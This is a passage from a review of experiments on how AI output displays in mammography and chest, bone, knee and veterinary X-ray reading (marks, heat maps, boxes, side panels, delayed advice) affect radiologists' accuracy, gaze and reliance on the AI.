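The score is the average share of cancers located across that range. It was 0.57 for unaided reading and 0.62 with on-demand CAD (P = .009), and it did not change when readers saw the prompts. For the 80 studies with a cancer, the improvement with on-demand CAD is about four more cancers located at the same false-alarm rate.

This is good evidence that on-demand CAD helped, but weaker evidence that it helped more than prompts did, because the P value compares it with unaided reading, not with prompted reading. The two displays also differed in timing. Readers could click for help while they were still deciding, but they saw the prompts only after recording an opinion, as in any interface that asks for a first judgement, and may have been reluctant to change it. Hiding the marks and offering help earlier could each explain some of the gain.

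A drawback of on-demand CAD is that it never shows the reader a cancer she doesn't click on, even if the program's score there is very high. How much this matters depends on how many cancers readers miss because they don't look at them, which eye tracking can estimate.

### What current AI changes in a reader's search

The experiments with ImageChecker and the on-demand workstations used earlier software. Current systems use deep learning, and their marks usually appear on the digital mammogram itself. These systems can also rate the examination as a whole, so they have uses beyond marking suspicious areas. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three: replacing one of the two radiologists who, in many countries, read each mammogram, sorting examinations by risk, and advising a radiologist before she decides.

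A second reader is useful because she may catch what the first missed, but she is less likely to do so if the same AI overlay has misled them both. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, includes a study in which both radiologists saw the same overlay.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer. The radiologists read them all unaided, then read them again at least 52 days later with a commercial AI system. When they opened an examination, the system immediately showed its risk category for the whole examination. They could then press a button to see marks on the image, with diamonds for calcifications and circles for soft tissue, each with a score from 1 to 100.

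The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Share of the breast covered by the reader's gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
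| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The changes in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. Gaze responded differently in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, where boxes visible from the start lengthened reading time.

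The radiologists looked longer at cancers and less at everything else, which Gommers and colleagues called a more efficient search. But *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the full study, warns that covering less of the breast could make readers miss cancers the AI has not detected.

The eye-tracking study was unlikely to reveal this problem because the AI put no cancers in its lowest risk category. Radiologists spent about five seconds less on low-risk examinations and recalled fewer of the women. The next category up included four women with cancer, too few to establish a pattern, but radiologists recalled them less often with AI (19 of 48 readings) than without it (22 of 48). One of them, a 50-year-old with an ill-defined mass, was recalled by eight radiologists without AI and four with it.

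The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, so readers could have improved their scores by copying it. But the extra second they spent on the cancers suggests that they examined the tissue more carefully at least sometimes.

Eye tracking also gives a rough idea of what on-demand CAD would leave unmarked. Without AI, the 12 radiologists missed a cancer in 165 readings. In about 21 of these their eyes never rested on it, in 50 they looked at it for a second or less, and in 94 they looked for longer and still did not recall the woman. A program that responds only to clicks could not help with the 21 and might not help with all of the 50. But readers had looked at most of the missed cancers and could have asked about them. The share that readers never look at may be larger in everyday screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists in the experiment knew cancer was more common than usual, and they may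 have searched harder.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Two experiments deliberately included wrong AI output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

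Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82% and 45.5%, respectively. The suggestion was only a category and needed no mark on the image, so radiologists made these errors with a clear view of the tissue.

The very experienced radiologists got 54.5% of answers wrong, but over-reliance may not explain all of those errors. The scale has several categories, so a radiologist can disagree with a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were also different from those with right ones, and may have been harder to read regardless of the suggestions.

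In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, most of them highly experienced (median 14 years), judge the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

False prompts had no such effect. In another 14 cases, the AI marked something in a woman without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, compared with 21% without it. One explanation is that the system showed any area with a score of 10 or more out of 100, so a prompt could have a reassuringly low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers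 marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and only two did so with AI. The readers may also have been more cautious about recalling women the second time.

The developers of such software could respond by lowering the threshold, so that it misses fewer cancers but shows more false prompts. The researchers recommended minimising missed cancers but warned against adding prompts. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. The history of early CAD also suggests that people who see hundreds of false prompts for every cancer get into the habit of dismissing them.

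### Marks at once or after a click

If a missing mark can stop readers from searching, letting them search before they see any marks might help. Gommers tested this in a second experiment, in which nine Dutch radiologists each read 150 mammograms three times: once without AI, once with the risk category visible and the marks behind a button, and once with everything visible immediately. The order varied between readers. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the selection deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, by giving a score below 43 out of 100 when there was cancer or 43 or more when there was none.

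The thesis gives separate averages for right and wrong AI output, and these imply that the 48 wrong cases consisted of nine cancers and 39 women without cancer. If a score of 43 or more counts as advice to recall the woman, the averages also give approximate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance:

| | No AI | Marks after a click | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all 150 cases | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
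| AUC, AI right (102 cases) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, AI wrong (48 cases) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Over-reliance | (46%) | 50% | 51% |
| Under-reliance | (17%) | 12% | 14% |

The figures in brackets show how often radiologists made the same mistakes without seeing the AI's advice. An AUC below 0.5 means they tended to find the healthy women's mammograms more suspicious than those of the women with cancer. This is plausible because the cases the AI got wrong included cancers that looked harmless and harmless tissue that looked like cancer.

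Both displays significantly improved the AUC when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Having to press a button to see the prompts did not protect the radiologists from automation bias. The AUC also reflects shifts in suspicion that are too small to change a recall decision, so those decisions changed less than one would expect from the AUC. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice, they made the same mistakes as the AI only four or five percentage points more often.

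Nine of the cancers had low AI scores, and the nine radiologists together read them 81 times in each condition. They recalled the woman in 22 readings without AI, 16 with the marks behind a button and 10 with everything visible. The difference between 16 and 10 was not statistically significant (P = .058, where the study required less than .017), but with so few cancers the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from showing the marks only on request.

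The button was also a much weaker barrier than the one Samulski and Hupse tested. The radiologists saw the risk category before they examined the image, so a wrong "low" could reassure them from the start. One click then revealed every mark, including those in places they had not thought to question. Gommers points out that the experiment did not test hiding the category. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred marks on request, and three of those seven also wanted to hide the category.

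All of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening programme would. The best evidence from actual screening is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If false reassurance had made them overlook many cancers, more women should have received a diagnosis between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. But the trial changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw, so it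 cannot show whether radiologists would have caught more of the remaining cancers with a different display.

Another approach is to tell the radiologist when the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, Hall (2026) describes a system that estimates how reliable the AI's interpretation of a mammogram is. The system, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, detected 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of the women it cleared did not have cancer. Neither figure measures whether radiologists who see the reliability estimate accept fewer wrong results.

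## Chest X-rays: outlines, heat maps and boxes over the image

The mammography programs mark suspicious tissue with small symbols or circles. Programs for chest X-rays often cover more of the image, by tracing the edge of a suspected abnormality, drawing a box around it or colouring it in with a heat map. The tissue underneath can be hard to read even without these marks, because ribs, blood vessels and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray, and the place where two ribs cross can look like a tumour.

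### One program's findings drawn three ways

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, kept the AI the same and changed only how it displayed its findings. They used 249 chest X-rays from patients who had come to a South Korean emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. All the patients had also had CT scans, and a chest radiologist used these to establish that 162 of the X-rays showed an important abnormality. A commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, marked each area that it gave a confidence score of at least 15%. The researchers displayed the marks in three ways:

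- **Outline:** a colourless line around the area, with the score beside it as a number.
- **Heat map:** a coloured patch over the area, red for high scores and blue for low ones.
- **Combined:** the patch, the line and the number together.

Five trainee radiologists read every X-ray three times, once with each display, at least a month apart and in random order. They had to decide whether the X-ray showed anything that needed further tests or treatment, and describe it. A "yes" counted as correct only if they had identified a real abnormality.

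| | Outline | Heat map | Combined | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (abnormal X-rays identified) | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Specificity (other X-rays cleared) | about 89% | about 89% | about 89% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Individual abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

The combined display was significantly better than the outline on sensitivity and accuracy, while the heat map was significantly better only on the number of individual abnormalities found. The gains were small. With the combined display, the average trainee identified about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays than with the outline.

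The displays that hid more of the image did better, even though blending a coloured patch into an X-ray weakens the contrast beneath it. Colour stands out on a grey image, and Hong and colleagues thought the extra attention it attracted might explain the higher detection rate. They also thought readers might overlook a faint blue patch, and that the line and number in the combined display would make such findings harder to ignore. Hiding tissue also matters less if the reader has a clean copy. The trainees probably did, because a survey afterwards asked how easily they could match the AI's result to the original image.

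The trainees may instead have reported some abnormalities because the AI had marked them, without being able to see them clearly. The AI alone identified far more abnormal X-rays than the trainees did, so any display that made them copy it more often would have raised their sensitivity. Copying it indiscriminately should also have lowered their specificity, because the AI raised false alarms on about 26 of the 87 X-rays without an important abnormality. Their specificity hardly changed, which suggests that the colour did not make them accept everything the AI marked.

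The study cannot settle the matter because the trainees never read the X-rays without AI and the results do not separate right AI output from wrong, but the totals set some limits. The AI correctly identified about 137 abnormal X-rays, while the average trainee identified about 110 with the outline and 116 with the combined display. Under-reliance was therefore at least 19% with the outline and 15% with the combined display, and higher if the trainees found abnormalities that the AI had missed. They raised only about ten false alarms each, so they accepted fewer than 40% of the AI's false alarms. The totals do not show how often they noticed abnormalities that the AI had left unmarked.

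### Adding a heat map to a score

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) did count right and wrong output separately. In the study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

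| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Over-reliance | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist identified and the share of X-rays without lesions that she cleared. The heat map improved balanced accuracy only by reducing false alarms.

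The radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images. The average radiologist judged about 39.5 images correctly with the heat map and 35.5 without it. If radiologists kept following the AI at the same rates, the heat map would increase the number of correct decisions as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed lesion and an unnecessary scan as equally serious, which they are not. Five wrong outputs are also too few to show that heat maps generally increase over-reliance.

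Senoner and colleagues concluded that heat maps made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This was true in their other experiment, where 48 factory workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs with a heat map and 86.4% without one. But the radiologists overruled wrong outputs less often with a heat map. A likely reason is that a missing component is obvious to a worker who looks in the right place, while a shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it.

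The radiologists who saw only a score did not know which part of the lung had caused it, so some or all of the benefit may have come from learning the location. A thin outline could have shown the location while hiding less of the image.

Marks on the image may help most when the reader is not a radiologist. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 doctors received correct advice about chest X-rays, sometimes with the relevant area marked. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency medicine doctors, while the 3.4% improvement among radiologists was not statistically significant. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment could show that marks reduced under-reliance but not whether they increased over-reliance. Doctors did not rate the advice significantly differently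 when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a radiologist.

### A heat map first, then a diagnosis

A heat map shows where the AI found its evidence, but not necessarily what it concluded. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the two by showing them one after the other. The images were X-rays of arms and hands rather than chests, and the participants were 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them, and 54 students of radiography. Each examination went as follows:

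1. The participant looked at a plain X-ray and decided whether it showed an abnormality, such as a fracture.
2. A heat map appeared over the image, and the participant decided again.
3. After repeating this for every image in the examination, the participant reviewed them all and gave an overall answer.
4. The AI's diagnosis appeared, either "abnormality" or "no abnormality", with its confidence as a percentage. The participant then gave a final answer.

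The diagnosis changed more decisions than the heat map did. Students said they had changed their minds 23.5% of the time after the heat map and 32.7% after the diagnosis. For radiographers, the figures were 14.3% and 19.3%. The effect on accuracy was also different:

| Correct answers | No AI | After heat map | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
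| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

On examinations with an abnormality, the heat map significantly reduced accuracy, and seeing the diagnosis then raised it above the starting point. Students fared worst with the heat map. Their accuracy on these examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7%, and recovered only to 59.9% after they saw the diagnosis.

The heat map may have confused people because it showed which areas had most influenced the AI's decision, so a bright patch could lie over healthy bone that the AI had correctly judged normal. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, colour appeared only where the program suspected an abnormality. Two displays that look alike can therefore mean opposite things, and viewers would need a legend to know which one they are looking at.

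The order of the steps also favoured the diagnosis, which came after participants had seen every image in the examination, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra look. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and more than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding a fracture. The experiment is better evidence that a bare heat map can mislead people than of how much a diagnosis would help in a hospital.

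### How boxes change where readers look

Eye tracking can show whether a mark replaces a reader's own search. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes visible from the start, and read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate an AI program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers that the program had these rates.

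Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a box in the right place, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box somewhere else. Of the 60 with neither, 48 had no box and 12 had a false box on something readers often mistake for a tumour, such as a nipple shadow.

When the box was right, the readers' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner on average and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The readers also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers called this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly". It would be reassuring if boxes caused it, because a reader who finds one lesion sooner could have more time to search for others.

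However, the session with boxes always came first, so the readers may have searched more widely because the task was new to them. Gommers and colleagues found that AI reduced the area readers looked at on mammograms, but in that study the session with AI came second. In both experiments, readers covered less of the image the second time, so practice might explain the apparent disagreement.

The appendix to the preprint of *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* offers a further hint. Its column headings contradict the main results, but if the main results are correct, two of the three readers also covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs in the first session on healthy X-rays without a box. A box cannot have drawn their eyes around those images, although knowing that the AI made mistakes might have made them search harder.

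### One reader who followed the boxes

The average gaze figures come only from X-rays with correct boxes. The readers' answers on the other images show how differently three people can use the same display. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Correct answers | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box display right (144 images), read without boxes | 112 | 110 | 107 |
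| Same images, read with boxes | 115 | 142 | 124 |
| Box display wrong (36 images), read without boxes | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| Same images, read with boxes | 28 | 4 | 23 |
| All 180 images, read without boxes | 138 | 133 | 130 |
| All 180 images, read with boxes | 143 | 146 | 147 |

Readers 2 and 3 did almost equally well overall with the boxes, but when the boxes were wrong, Reader 3 gave 23 correct answers and Reader 2 gave four. Of the 12 lesions that the simulated AI left unmarked, Reader 2 found two in the session with boxes and eight in the later session without them. On the 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, Reader 2 gave two correct answers with boxes and seven without. Judging by the totals, on the 12 X-rays with a lesion and a box in the wrong place, Reader 2 found none of the lesions with boxes and eight without.

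Practice cannot explain this pattern, because Reader 2 did worse in the second session on the images where the boxes had been right. The most likely explanation is that this reader mostly followed the boxes. Reader 2 was also by far the fastest, taking a median of about 5 seconds per correctly marked X-ray, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. This reader looked at about half of the lung area.

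Results from one reader can't establish how common such behaviour is, and each kind of error appeared on only 12 images. The invented errors may also have been easier or harder to spot than a real program's. Still, Reader 2 got 13 more images right overall with the boxes, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of five radiologists. Their simulated AI labelled each chest X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and in one condition it also drew a box around the suspicious area. It wrongly called four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. A set of more than 12 wrong outputs would help.

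| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Label only | Label and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| False alarms | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers in the session with boxes than with labels alone, but false alarms did not differ significantly. Yet the missed cancers had no boxes in either session, because the AI had called those X-rays normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time, and familiarity could have had the same effect.

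In another session with labels alone, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not stay in the patient's file. False alarms fell to 80.5%, the same rate as with boxes. Radiologists may find it harder to disagree with an AI when someone could later find a record of the disagreement.

### What doctors want on the image

Three of the five trainees in Hong and colleagues' study liked the combined display best. It received the highest ratings for visibility, ease of interpretation and the feeling that it improved accuracy, but also for visual fatigue. Hong and colleagues warned that so much information in one overlay might tire radiologists who read many X-rays in limited time. Adding an outline to a heat map improved detection, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the outline may not be worth the extra strain.

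Heat maps were much less popular in Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, a survey of 28 doctors and five medical students, few of them radiologists. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were, participants rated boxes 3.67, heat maps 2.73, and a diagnosis with no explanation 3.24. They thought heat maps would slow them down, and gave their highest rating to a box with a written report. They also made the most false diagnoses with heat maps. However, they judged only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation, so this result may depend on which images they saw.

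Preferences also depend on whether doctors can remove the overlay. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed ten AI experts and 11 Thai radiologists who used AI for chest X-rays every day. The radiologists considered heat maps and confidence scores the most useful output, but many wanted to form their own opinion before seeing them. Several said they read the original X-ray, made a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then went back to the X-ray to check any differences.

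For this they wanted a heat map they could switch on and off with a click, over an image the same size as the original. One wanted each coloured area labelled with its abnormality, and another was annoyed when the software produced a separate heat map for every tiny finding. A switch would let a radiologist inspect the tissue without moving the AI's evidence to cards beside the image. She could still turn the overlay on before looking at the image herself, and none of these chest X-ray experiments tested whether having the choice reduces over-reliance.

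## Medical images with AI output beside the image or shown later

An on-off switch lets a radiologist uncover tissue that an overlay has hidden. Other designs leave the image she reads unmarked and show the AI output in a separate panel or on a second copy of the image. Others show the output only after she has recorded an opinion.

### A card that says where to look

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel that showed the AI's answer in its own area of the screen. The 56 participants were clinically trained, though 26 were still medical students. Each participant judged 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance and made six of the 24 wrong, but did not tell participants how often the AI erred.

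Half of the participants also had a "View evidence" button. It opened a card that named a region to check and described what to look for there, such as blunting of the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card gave no diagnosis, score or heat map, and left the X-ray unmarked.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often participants switched their gaze between the advice and the image, and how long they looked at the image. The researchers also noted when someone accepted the advice without zooming in, inspecting part of the image or opening the card (called "unchecked acceptance" below).

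| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | | |
| Looks between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time on the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Unchecked acceptance | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| **Right advice (estimates)** | | |
| Looks between advice and image | about 3.7 | about 4.4 |
| Time on the image | about 3.3 s | about 3.6 s |
| Unchecked acceptance | about 66% | about 73% |

The card was associated with about 2.5 extra looks and 0.9 extra seconds per X-ray when the advice was wrong, but only about 0.7 extra looks and 0.3 extra seconds when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant. The estimates for right advice were calculated from the coefficients in Han and colleagues' statistical models.

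A display that helps people catch errors should produce this pattern, but the wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays. If those images were harder to read, the card may have encouraged participants to check difficult images more, rather than wrong advice. Participants with the card also seem to have taken about a second longer to answer, and they spent the same share of their time on the image.

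The evidence on unchecked acceptance is weaker. The fall from 37.5% to 31.0% was not significant, and the measure is biased towards the card, because opening it counted as a check and only half of the participants could open it. When the advice was right, unchecked acceptance seems to have risen. But acceptance counted as unchecked whenever no checking action was recorded, so it includes people who studied the X-ray carefully without touching the controls.

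Over-reliance was 48.8% without the card and 43.5% with it, a difference of nine answers out of 168. Han and colleagues did not treat this as evidence that the card improved diagnosis. No group saw the same evidence as an overlay, so the experiment cannot show whether a card works better than a box on the image.

### A diagnosis before the AI answers

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used a second-reader display. Their participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student completed one session with AI and one without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, each X-ray involved four steps:

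1. The student ticked any visible signs of disease, such as bony growths, and recorded a diagnosis of "positive" or "negative".
2. The student rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's diagnosis appeared with a score and a heat map over the X-ray.
4. The student kept or changed the diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

The images came from a public repository that already had a grade for each knee. By those grades, the AI was right about 35 of the 50. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and found 23 of them too borderline to call positive or negative. The researchers therefore scored the students' answers in two ways:

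| | Repository's grades, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses changed after seeing the AI | 243 of 2,550 (9.5%) | 101 of 1,377 (7.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 184 | 61 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 59 | 40 |
| Net gain in accuracy | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Over-reliance | 52% | 35% |
| Under-reliance | 27% | 15% |

About three changes helped for every one that harmed when judged by the repository's grades, but only about three for every two when judged by the panel's. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 borderline images, where 116 changes were helpful and 26 harmful by the repository's grades. The AI was trained on other images from the same repository, so it may have steered students towards the repository's way of grading borderline knees rather than helping them see disease. The panel's grades were not necessarily right either,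 since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

### What the first judgement reveals

A judgement recorded before the AI output is shown reveals whether someone who agrees with a wrong output had already made the same mistake. On the 27 clear images, the students accepted a wrong AI diagnosis 107 times. They changed a right answer to a wrong one only 40 times, so in at least 67 of the 107 cases the student had already made the mistake. The over-reliance rate of 35% therefore greatly overstates how often the AI led students to change a right answer to a wrong one. The AI may still have done harm in the other cases by reassuring students who would otherwise have reconsidered.

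Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI output shows this split for the same person and image, while experiments that compare separate sessions can only estimate it from averages. The method is common in medical research. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical case studies of tasks ranging from reading heart traces to endoscopy, and all seven recorded an unaided diagnosis before participants saw any AI output.

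The record is only useful if the first judgement is independent. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that asking for a first judgement made the students look more carefully than usual. By the repository's grades, these judgements were right 60.4% of the time, the same as the students' answers in the session without AI.

The influence of long experience with an AI is harder to rule out. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay participants gave an initial estimate before seeing each piece of AI advice, and repeated exposure to the AI could shift those estimates too. A radiologist who has used the same program for years may have picked up some of its tendencies, and a first judgement would not reveal them.

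A change of mind after seeing AI output also doesn't prove that the AI caused it, because people sometimes correct themselves when they look again. To measure how often that happens, an experiment would need a group that gets a second look without any AI output.

### How delay affects acceptance

Baltay and colleagues always showed the AI output after the first judgement, so they could not test whether the delay itself helped. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The unmarked X-ray was on the left of the screen and the AI output was in a panel beside it, with a red triangle next to any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis,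 which was the only difference between the groups.

| | AI output from the start | After a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Over-reliance | 38% | 34% |
| Under-reliance | 4% | 6% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance come from findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the right answer was most certain for those. The delay made people less likely to accept AI output whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so even a small rise in under-reliance could cancel out a larger fall in over-reliance. These differences are small for an experiment with 19 people.

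The clearest evidence that the flags influenced radiologists comes from findings near the 60% threshold. A finding the AI rates at 61% should look much like one it rates at 59%, but only the first had a red triangle. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding rose by about 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points in the other group.

The group with delayed output changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional decisions. It revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The students in the knee experiment changed their minds more often, but still in at most 22% of disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that people disregard late advice because considering it means reopening a question they have already settled. The delay therefore led the radiologists to mostly keep their own opinions, including mistaken ones.

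### What a first judgement costs in time

Baltay and colleagues did not report how long the extra steps took. Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to work more slowly when the AI output was shown later, but found no measurable difference. The two groups' median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds, and their means were 189 and 191. Times varied so much between radiologists that the experiment could have missed a moderate slowdown. Both groups had to enter an answer for all 33 findings, so a provisional diagnosis added little work. In a hospital where radiologists normally write one report at the end, recording an earlier opinion would be an extra task.

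The added reading time may be greater for CT scans, which consist of many images. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI for finding small growths in the lungs, estimated that second-reader displays added 77.5 seconds per case, while concurrent displays saved 11.4 seconds. Neither change was statistically significant, so the amount of added time remains uncertain.

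A hospital could limit the extra work by asking radiologists for a first judgement, before they see the AI output, on only a random sample of cases. This would still show how often the AI changed their minds, but would not protect their independence on the remaining cases.

### Whether people use a separate panel

One objection to separate panels is that people have to match a location from memory. The evidence card partly avoided this by naming a part of the body that trained readers can find. A written description would be less useful for locating a tiny spot among many blood vessels.

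A marked copy next to the clean original is more precise. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists used this arrangement to search 100 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The copy had each suspected aneurysm outlined in red with a probability, and the radiologists could look at either version first. With the marked copy available, the junior radiologist's median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's from 89 to 103.

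That increase includes time spent judging the AI's suggestions as well as any time spent matching the two images. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, reading also took longer when boxes lay directly on chest X-rays, so the separation may not be the cause. To measure the time added by matching alone, researchers would have to show the same AI output on the image to one group and beside it to another. None of these medical experiments did so.

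In the veterinary experiment, flags in a panel strongly influenced radiologists who saw them from the start, which is evidence against the idea that people simply ignore the panel. Radiologists mostly disregarded the same panel when it appeared later.

Optional evidence is easier to ignore than the AI's answer. In Han and colleagues' experiment, participants with the card took a recorded checking action on only 38% of the X-rays with wrong advice. Opening the card counted as a checking action, so they left it closed on at least 62% of those X-rays.

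In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied the everyday hospital use of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. When the software detected a clot, radiologists saw an orange alert and a preview of the most relevant slice with a heat map over it. The full scan had no AI markings. The typical radiologist moved the pointer over the preview for only 32% of the alerts, yet radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results overall.

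The researchers divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they used the preview:

| Share of alerts where they used the preview | Agreement when the AI detected a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggested that the group that used the AI least relied on their own reading, while the group that used it most found reasons to reject its errors. This cannot be confirmed because the hospital did not record what radiologists thought before they saw the alert. For the same reason, it is unclear why radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

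A panel can also draw attention away from parts of the image that it does not cover. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which a report form appeared beside a chest X-ray. When AI had filled in the form, readers were faster and more accurate, and novices became as accurate as more experienced readers. But with structured forms, readers looked less at areas not included on the form, such as the tops of the lungs.

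### What clinicians say they want

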